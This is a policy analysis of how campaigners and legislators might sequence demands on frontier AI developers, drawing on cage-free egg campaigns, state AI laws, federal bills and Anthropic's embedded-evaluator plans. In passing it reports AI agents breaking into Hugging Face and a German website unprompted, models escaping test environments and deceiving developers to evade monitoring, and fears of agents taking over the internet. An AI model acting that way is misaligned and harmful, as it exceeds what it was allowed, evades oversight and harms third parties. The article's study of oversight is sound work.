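# Escalation ladders for demands on frontier AI developers: possible sequences and how they compare

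## What is an escalation ladder of demands, and when does one step help the next?

An escalation ladder is a planned sequence of demands, ordered from least to most burdensome, in which winning each demand should make the next easier to win. In AI policy, the demands are usually made of a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Campaigners, researchers, some of these companies' employees and a few of their leaders want frontier developers to accept limits that would cost them money or slow them down, but they disagree about what to ask for first. The order matters because a badly chosen first demand can use up attention and goodwill needed for a later one.

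Each step in a ladder is a demand with a stated test of whether the company has met it. "Publish the results of dangerous-capability tests within thirty days of every release" would qualify, but "Take safety seriously" would not, because nobody could say when a company had done it. Without such a test, a company can meet a demand by relabeling, which means renaming or lightly adapting what it already does.

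### What campaigners ask for

The easiest demand for a developer to meet is to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for (such as help with building a biological weapon) and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes the framework and can rewrite it unless a law prevents this. Anthropic has proposed such a law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists what the law would require of developers above certain thresholds, including a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and notice to the responsible agency within 15 days of a serious security incident.

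A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests models or checks a developer's safety claims. A company that picks its own evaluator could choose the most lenient one, so Anthropic's proposal includes a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access inside the company, whereas an ordinary evaluator may see only a finished model for a short time. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic granted embedded access in September 2026.

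A binding threshold is a level of capability, computing power or risk beyond which a developer must stop or add safeguards, and which someone other than the developer can enforce. A company's promise to halt at a certain level does not count if the company alone decides when it has reached that level. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas as going well beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

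The remaining terms concern the speed of AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without necessarily stopping it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants enough pacing to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A conditional pause is a promise to stop developing more capable models if every other major developer credibly does the same. Automated AI R&D means using AI models to do the research and engineering that produces the next models. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated R&D through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

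These pieces fit together in at least four orders:

- Frameworks first: developers publish safety frameworks, and legislators later make them enforceable.
- Verification first: outside evaluators get access, and their findings support later limits.
- Conditional pause first: each developer promises to stop if the others do, which creates a need for ways to check.
- Binding limits first: a government sets an enforceable limit, however crude, and refines it later.

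Actual proposals are rarely this pure, but some come close. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates a three-step plan that amounts to a verification-first ladder: embedded evaluators in the companies, then democratic governments and industry governing the pace of AI together, then coordination with China on safety while the US keeps its export controls. Of these steps, Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first.

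### The cage-free model

Something has to move a company up the ladder, such as legislation or a corporate campaign, which is sustained pressure on a named company to adopt a specific policy. Jamie Harris (2023), in *Corporate campaigns work*, argued that people worried about AI should learn from animal advocates, who had won about 3,000 new corporate policies in a decade, many of them pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Harris thought AI governance had expert institutes and small protest groups such as PauseAI, but nothing between them like the animal movement's permanent paid staff, who keep up pressure on particular companies.

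The egg campaigns follow a fairly regular course. Advocates first approach a company in private, offering evidence of what customers want and help finding suppliers. If the company refuses, they go public with petitions, protests and bad press. Different groups often take the two roles: Compassion in World Farming works closely with industry, while The Humane League is willing to use pressure. If the company still holds out, some campaigners turn to the firms that supply it or buy from it. After a company pledges, advocates track its progress for years and publish which companies have delivered and which have fallen behind.

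When Harris wrote, 88% of the companies whose deadlines had passed had kept their promise. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reported a higher rate for pledges due by 2024. The largest batch, more than 1,000 pledges or about 40% of the total, was due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64% of all pledges due by 2025, according to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*. That 64% includes older pledges, most of which companies had kept, so the rate for the 2025 batch alone must be lower.

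Kept pledges also don't prove that campaigns caused the change, because new laws could also explain it. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, and ten US states have since banned them or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. The most useful evidence Faunalytics cites is a study of 44 countries over 13 years. Each new corporate pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing, even after the researchers controlled for legislation. That effect is small, but advocates have won thousands of pledges. In the US, the cage-free share of hens rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%. So the model works, on the whole, for the kind of demand it was designed for.

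### When a company gives in

Whether it would work on AI companies is less clear, and the best discussion of that took place in the comments under Harris's post. Tyler Johnston, who had recently left The Humane League's corporate campaigns to explore similar work on AI, offered a rule for predicting when a company will concede:

expected cost of resisting the campaign ≥ expected cost of conceding

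The left side includes bad publicity, unhappy employees and business partners, and the risk of harsher regulation. The right side is what the company would lose by doing what the campaigners ask, less any credit it gets for doing so, plus the risk of looking like an easy target next time. Johnston said the rule came from experience rather than statistical analysis. Johnston also called it an oversimplification, because executives sometimes act out of conviction, but still thought something like it explained most of the variation in which companies give in.

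The record on egg pledges since then fits fairly well. Many multinationals have kept the same pledge in one region and not in another. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release on LiveNews.co.nz, draws on the companies' own reports. In 2025, 99.2% of the hotel group IHG's US hotels met its cage-free commitment, compared with 0% in Greater China. Unilever has finished the switch in Europe and North America, but had reached only 7% across Asia and Oceania in 2023, the latest year for which it has given a figure, and has said it will drop the global goal. Cage-free eggs are harder to find in much of Asia, which makes conceding more expensive, and a broken promise there probably does less damage to a Western brand.

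The rule fits less well within one country. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists US food manufacturers that buy in the same egg market. Hershey has been fully cage-free since 2022 and Campbell's since 2025, while Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods removed their policies and missed their deadlines. Either these firms differ greatly in their exposure to bad publicity, or conviction matters more than the rule implies.

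Johnston's worry about AI concerned the right side, the cost to the company of agreeing. A food company can start buying cage-free eggs within weeks or months and pays a low-double-digit percentage more for one ingredient, a small cost it can calculate beforehand. A frontier developer that accepts a meaningful safeguard may fall behind its rivals, and if leading in AI is worth what the companies believe, that loss may have no upper bound. Johnston cited Google, which held over 90% of web search and still went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. A campaign would have to threaten an enormous loss to outweigh the risk of falling behind.

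Harris replied that the race also gives campaigners leverage. If losing a few months would hurt a company so badly, campaigners can put strong pressure on it with anything that risks such a delay. This largely persuaded Johnston, who became much less certain that no campaign could ever hurt a company enough.

One way to extend their exchange is to measure both sides in lost time. A campaign that could delay a developer by two weeks, say by distracting managers and prompting researchers to leave, might win an outside test that takes one week, but it would not win a six-month halt. A fiercer race makes each lost week matter more on both sides, so the comparison stays the same.

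### From one demand to a sequence

Johnston's rule covers a single demand. To extend it to a ladder, one has to let earlier steps change the sums for later ones. A hook is something an early concession leaves behind that makes a later demand cheaper to grant or costlier to refuse. A company then grants a step when

R + r ≥ C − c

where R is the cost the campaign can impose by itself, C is what the step would cost the company if nothing had gone before, r is what the hooks add to the cost of resisting, and c is what they take off the cost of conceding. Rearranged, the hooks together (r + c) must be worth at least C − R.

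Suppose a campaign can impose a burden of 12 units on a developer each time it refuses a demand (all numbers here are invented). Publishing a safety framework would impose a burden of 2 units, admitting embedded evaluators 10, and accepting a binding limit on training 60. The developer therefore publishes the framework and admits the evaluators, but it refuses the training limit because conceding would be 48 units more burdensome than resisting. The first two concessions bring the limit nearer only if they give the campaign a way to close that gap.

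A run of early victories is therefore weak evidence for a ladder. The campaign in the example would have won the framework and the evaluators as separate demands, in either order. Evidence for a ladder must show that the refused step has become easier.

Animal advocates have encountered something similar. Their more expensive demand is the Better Chicken Commitment, which dates from 2016 and covers chickens raised for meat. It has five requirements, including more space and slower-growing breeds, and meeting them raises production costs by 6% to 22%. Faunalytics found that by February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6% of the commitments due by 2025, and 76% of the companies had not publicly reported any progress. The comparison with eggs is imperfect, since the chicken campaign is younger and asks for several changes at once. But success with eggs clearly did not make the more expensive demand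 cheap enough to deliver.

### Four kinds of hook

Information mostly makes demands harder to resist. A company that publishes test results, incident reports or figures on its use of computing power gives outsiders material for their next demand. In the egg industry, Sarfas reported that fifteen global companies had broken down their cage-free figures by region for the first time, and in November 2026 advocates used regional figures of this kind to build their case against ten multinationals. The pressure has increased, but none of the ten has yet confirmed meeting its pledge in Asia. In AI, the AI Futures Project published a proposal on 10 November 2026 for verified disclosure of how developers allocate their computing power, and called it "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier". Eight days later it proposed pacing AI by reallocating that computing power.

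A legal duty also exposes companies that resist to penalties and lawsuits as well as bad publicity, and unlike publicity, it does not fade when journalists lose interest. Even a modest duty, such as having to publish a safety framework and follow it, gives legislators a text to amend, which is usually easier than passing a first statute. The law also covers competitors. Faunalytics argues that enforceable animal welfare standards bring slower companies along and create a fair market for those that moved early.

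An institution here means a body with the staff, access and know-how to carry out a later step. It helps mainly by making it easier for developers to concede. A developer that already has evaluators in the building, and has agreed with them on what they may see and publish, can more easily give them a further power than a developer starting from nothing. Johnston described an example from chicken farming. Advocates wanted slower-growing breeds but did not yet know which were best, so they got companies to promise that by 2024 they would use whatever breeds the certifier G.A.P. approved once it finished its research. Johnston wished in 2023 that AI had a certifier with that kind of standing.

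Some developers now say they want such bodies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and keep policymakers informed, and says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. But an institution can be too weak to serve as a hook. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework built around compulsory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model.

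A precedent is an accepted practice or principle that campaigners can cite later. It makes a demand harder to resist, since a company cannot easily call impossible what it or a competitor already does. It may also make a demand easier to concede, if the practice harms the business less than managers feared. Amodei describes the effect in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few such messages those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The account favors Amodei's own company and includes no figures, but it is plausible in an industry where a few firms compete for the same researchers.

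### When rivals accept the same limit

Conceding a demand has a direct cost for a company, such as staff time and delayed sales, and a competitive cost, which is what the company loses by slowing down while its rivals do not. The competitive cost is probably the main obstacle to a costly step, and hooks inside one company do little to reduce it.

In the example, suppose 10 of the training limit's 60 units are direct costs and 50 are competitive. If rivals that make up half of the competition accept the same limit, the competitive cost falls to 25 and the total to 35, which shrinks the gap from 48 to 23. Hooks could close the remaining gap. Information worth 8 and a legal duty worth 10 would raise the cost of resisting from 12 to 30, and an institution worth 5 would lower the cost of conceding from 35 to 30. The developer would then grant the limit.

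That calculation uses assumptions favorable to the campaigners. Even if every other developer had signed, one rival near the frontier that hadn't might leave the signatories with most of their competitive disadvantage. The Dutch chicken industry is a more hopeful example. Companies elsewhere have mostly failed to deliver the Better Chicken Commitment, but all Dutch producers have met a stricter standard, apparently because the entire supply chain cooperated.

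ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agree that AI development needs to slow down, and that acting on this is harder. Such agreement does not reduce the competitive disadvantage of slowing down until each company can see that the others are keeping to it.

### Three ways a ladder can fail

The developer may refuse the first demand because it expects the later ones. Suppose it would lose 12 units once by refusing to publish the safety framework, after which the campaigners give up, and only 2 by publishing it. If the ladder then runs all the way to the top, the developer will also lose 10 units from the evaluators and 30 from the training limit, with hooks and rivals as above. If it thinks the chance of going all the way to the top is above one in four, it expects to lose less by refusing the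 first demand.

A company has no reason to fear a hook that only makes the next demand easier to accept, because it can still refuse that demand as easily as before. It does have reason to fear a hook that makes the next demand harder to refuse, so a ladder that relies on penalties should meet resistance at earlier steps than one that relies on shared institutions and on rivals moving together. Advocates in AI can hardly hide the later steps, because they publish their plans.

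Campaigners can make the problem worse by demanding more immediately after a company concedes. Advocates disagree about whether to praise or attack partial progress, but Johnston, writing about an animal campaign, noted that an immediate new demand teaches the company "We'll punish you even if you make progress."

A ladder can also fail because its supporters stop campaigning after an early win. The 12 units of pressure in the example stand for the work of volunteers, donors, journalists and employees who sign letters. If the published framework satisfies enough of them that the pressure drops to 8, short of the 10 needed for the developer to accept evaluators, the developer will refuse. According to Faunalytics, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge observed that new cage-free pledges stopped when the campaigns paused.

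Getting companies to keep their pledges takes pressure too. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 cage-free goal (Humane World for Animals, *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*). Ahold Delhaize, another large grocer, had postponed its own 2025 deadline, and it set a new one of 2032 only after advocates campaigned against it again. The last holdouts tend to be the hardest to move, so a campaign that escalates its demands needs to grow stronger just when its supporters have most reason to feel they have won.

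Finally, progress may stop at the early step. A developer might answer every call for a training limit by pointing to its evaluators, or a legislature might require testing without any power to block a release and treat the issue as settled. Something similar happened in Canada, where most of the egg industry moved to "enriched" cages instead of giving up cages. Enriched cages have about 20% more space, a nest box, a perch and a mat. Producers who have just paid for new cages have a reason to keep them, so this concession probably made the next one harder to win. Three-quarters of Canadians find enriched cages unacceptable, and 18% of the country's hens are cage-free.

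## Does publishing safety frameworks lead to binding rules?

In the most familiar ladder, developers publish safety frameworks, outsiders check them, and then a government makes their thresholds binding. This ladder is attractive partly because the first step is easy. A developer that already tests its models can describe those tests in a few weeks without giving up any of its lead.

Published frameworks also give legislators definitions they can use. A law has to define the dangers it covers, the events companies must report and the point at which a model is too risky to release, and few legislatures could have written those definitions alone in 2023. Anthropic published a framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. The leading companies' frameworks came to cover much the same dangers, chiefly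 biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D. A legislature could then require slower companies to do what the leaders had already shown was possible.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also argues for starting with disclosure because the risks were uncertain. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people build biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write narrower rules once the risks were definite.

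But putting disclosure before binding rules was also a second choice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then shifted from liability toward transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. Some advocates were therefore demanding binding rules before any disclosure law existed, which makes it harder to credit disclosure with the binding proposals of 2026.

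### The Cognition campaign

In 2024 Johnston's new nonprofit, The Midas Project, tried to win the first step the way animal advocates win egg pledges. Its first major target was Cognition, a startup less than a year old with a $2 billion valuation. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, writes and runs code and browses the web by itself. By then, nearly all the leading AI companies had published or promised a policy on testing for risks. The campaigners could find no safety policy of any kind from Cognition, and it did not answer their emails. They called on it to release "an industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy" and asked supporters to sign a petition, post on social media, and email or phone specific people.

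Johnston picked Cognition because it made risky systems, was far behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. Animal advocates had also built their movement by starting with small targets, moving from foie gras in local restaurants to McDonald's.

Commenters on the announcement doubted the choice of Cognition. One thought that it built on other companies' models and did perhaps 1% or less of the training itself, so a policy there would not affect the most important models. Another pointed out that Cognition sells to businesses rather than consumers, and suggested working through employees, regulators and investors. Johnston replied that the animal movement had been most successful with catering firms, which also sell to institutions, because a caterer loses a multimillion-dollar contract when a hospital or university switches to a competitor.

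Cognition is not known to have announced such a policy, so the campaign can't be counted as a success. One attempt by a new group with few resources is weak evidence about AI campaigns in general. But if Cognition ignored the request, a demand can fail even when granting it would take very little effort, because ignoring it takes even less. The large developers had mostly published frameworks without a campaign of this kind, so its methods had little to do with the first step's success elsewhere.

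### How publication became a legal duty

Legislators did more than campaigners to bring about the first step. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic).

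| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever their revenue |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Test models and reduce systemic risks; signatories of a code of practice also give regulators a framework |
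| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, alongside a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
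| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

The state laws require a company to keep the commitments in its safety framework but don't specify what those commitments should be. Under SB 53, the developer chooses and describes its own thresholds and must then follow that description, so a framework with few commitments places little obligation on it. The developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

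The EU's penalties are also much larger. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California can collect at most $1 million for one violation, or 0.005% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million. A California fine is too small to change a decision about a major release, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

The state laws will produce less public information than they seem to promise. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that their definition of a critical safety incident depends on actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Developers might not have to report an agent that breaks into a website but hurts nobody. In California, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which from 2027 must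 publish a summary once a year, but the summary is anonymized, so campaigners will rarely learn from it which company had an incident.

Companies' voluntary practice did become law, so the first link held. CSIS sees "signs of an emerging consensus" on rules that make developers implement and publish frameworks. But most of the companies these laws cover had already published one, and the main change for them is that they can no longer quietly drop it. None of the three laws in the table would have covered Cognition in 2024, when it had no frontier model of its own.

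The EU also took the steps in a different order. It passed a binding statute first, without an earlier disclosure law, and the experts who drafted the code of practice then borrowed from company frameworks to fill in the details.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

No American statute yet contains the last step, so the later links are harder to test. The clearest case so far is Anthropic, which backed the disclosure laws and then asked for more. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay of the same name, says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI is advancing so fast.

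The proposal covers models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if the developer earns over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI R&D. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The spending test would also cover a company that has few sales because it uses its best models only internally. The rules would address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated R&D that could make the other three worse.

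Besides the safety framework, risk reports and incident notices, a covered developer would have to test its models, publish a summary of the results, and publish a system card (a report on one model's abilities and risks). California and New York already require much of this. Anthropic would add the risk reports, a published review by at least one independent evaluator, and a security program to protect the models from theft.

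The government could then "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei would also let the government reverse a release, and he compares these powers to the Federal Aviation Administration's authority to ground unsafe airplanes. Fines would depend on the company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

This one proposal contains all three steps of the ladder, but Anthropic still suggests that policymakers could start with lighter rules and tighten them as models advance and evaluators gain experience. Amodei also sees a possible higher step, with harsher rules if the most powerful systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airplanes, but he thinks it is too early to write those rules.

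### The three proposals before Congress

Congress took up the later steps at about the same time. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's duties. The bill would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. So there was an American bill with all three steps less than seven months after SB 53 took effect.

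*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
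| Outside checking | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding rule | No binding federal safety standards, but dangerous models can be blocked | Each advanced model needs approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Limits on pace | None | None | Regulators can require them |

None of these is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an outline that starts on the lowest step, with compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports. The draft then goes further than the usual ladder by letting CAISI make a company set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a specified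 amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI R&D.

The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Institute for Security and Technology had argued in June that liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences, and complained that OpenAI's federal blueprint stated such liability only as a principle.

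Its weak point is speed. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. Even if Congress passed it by March 2027, which would be remarkably quick, those measures would not apply until September 2028. Passage is also far from certain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

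### Did disclosure cause this, or did incidents?

A rival explanation is that frightening events led to the binding proposals, and would have done so whatever companies had published beforehand. The timing supports this. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The change was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. Mythos is also central to Amodei's account of why transparency stopped being enough.

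In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days House members had a "kill switch" bill ready. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a response to the attack. Schiff cited rogue agents when he called for legislation in September. Jacobs cited models that break out of test environments and complained that "the companies write their own rules". That complaint is closer to a criticism of the first step than an acknowledgment that it helped.

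Disclosure duties also did not make every important incident public. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reports that OpenAI agents hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials knew about the hack for weeks before Reuters revealed it in September.

These events raised the pressure that campaigners can bring without help from earlier steps (R in the inequality for hooks). A campaign that had started by demanding binding limits would have gained just as much from these events.

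But incidents can't be the whole explanation. Irwin described a Congress occupied with other matters while the incidents accumulated. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still found consensus "elusive" and President Trump opposed to regulation. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the administration's approach as approval before release in all but name. In between, AI companies' employees issued warnings, the companies themselves asked for regulation, and Democrats won control of Congress, starting in January, in the midterm elections.

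The June draft is the best evidence that disclosure gives later rules something to build on. It uses the same concepts as the state laws, including "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", but adjusts the definitions. For instance, it drops the requirement of actual harm from the definition of an incident, but also leaves out models that deceive their developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* called it probably no coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after Illinois legislators acted on their own bill. Each new state law adds to a patchwork of rules, which gives companies a reason to want a single set of federal rules.

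A company that wants one federal law may mainly want to be rid of the state laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because it overrode so much state law. The July bill narrowed the override, and none of the December proposals would displace stronger state laws. If the June draft had passed quickly, the early state laws would have helped produce a federal law that blocked stronger state laws.

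Disclosure may also have helped because the public learned what Mythos could do from tests that Anthropic ran and published. Without this practice, the jump in hacking ability might have remained unknown outside the company until someone misused it. But Anthropic was publishing such findings before any state required it, so this supports voluntary publication more than it supports the disclosure laws.

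Incidents and capability jumps probably explain why binding proposals arrived in 2026, while earlier disclosure explains much of their wording on frameworks and incident reports. Disclosure had less influence on the newer parts, such as limits on the pace of development. California's latest bills are consistent with both explanations. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), legislators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI on 7 December, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. California has the oldest disclosure law in the country, but its legislators also saw the same news as legislators elsewhere. Equally strong bills from states with no disclosure law would be more informative, because they would suggest that disclosure was not a necessary first step.

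### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. A ladder that begins with documents written by companies seems to make capture more likely, since legislators who adopt the companies' definitions may miss the same risks the companies missed.

The most damaging evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to legislators and that Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan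 Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of not blocking it.

The draft would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws and stopped state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The October draft does not seem to meet that condition. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress. For advocates of a ladder, this is the worst part of the draft because it removes the next step after publishing frameworks.

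Anthropic has a partial defense. The Trump administration had already targeted the company, and a government that can block any model can use that power to punish a firm it dislikes. Amodei asked in June for protection against political favoritism, and a court hearing is a normal way to provide it. That doesn't justify the one-sided list of harms or the ban on action by state courts. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on security and automated R&D.

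The related charge that large companies welcome regulation because it burdens small competitors fits these proposals poorly, because a startup would have to become very large before it faced most of the costs. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt any developer below both $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in R&D spending, and the June draft in Congress exempted those with revenue under $50 million.

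The three December bills that followed Anthropic's draft all give the government broader powers to block a model than the draft did, and none of them overrides stronger state laws. These differences suggest that Anthropic did not capture the process. The industry may still influence the outcome later, since committees can weaken a bill and regulators will have to write the detailed standards.

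## Should outside verification come first?

A developer that writes its own safety framework usually also decides whether it is complying. It runs the tests, interprets the results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The verification-first ladder starts with a demand that outsiders get enough access to check the developer's compliance. Its supporters argue that nobody can rely on a company's promise about thresholds or pace until outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping it.

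This matters most for costly promises. In the earlier example, a developer barely accepted a limit on training after rivals making up half of the competition had accepted it, which reduced its costs by 25 units. The full reduction depended on the rivals keeping their word. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that they are secretly training anyway, it can expect a reduction of only 12.5 units, and it refuses. If an outsider could confirm that the rivals had stopped, the developer could expect the full 25 units and would accept again.

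### Amodei's three steps

The main example of this ladder is the plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from September. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. The plan has three steps:

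1. **Embedded evaluators.** A team inside each frontier developer checks whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
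3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. But he says the steps need not come strictly in order. Only the first step was a commitment, and Anthropic asked governments to require the same of other developers. Anthropic could hardly have promised the other two steps by itself. Still, the plan committed it to outside scrutiny without setting how much it would slow down.

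In November Amodei outlined a possible federal law with five principles:

- a duty on developers to assess the risks of their models
- tests and audits
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- a speed limit, to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement)
- pacing of frontier development more generally

Risk assessments, audits and evaluators produce information, while speed limits and pacing restrict development. One law would contain all five, so Amodei is not asking legislators to finish the work on verification before they set limits.

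He also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That is a clear change from the draft bill Politico published a month earlier, in which Anthropic proposed overriding three states' laws.

### What Anthropic has done since September

About a week after the first essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards, and assess whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for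 what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The second evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

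The METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The role Amodei described for embedded evaluators is to verify, report and assess, with no power to stop a training run or a release.

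Three weeks later, METR published two documents based on extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

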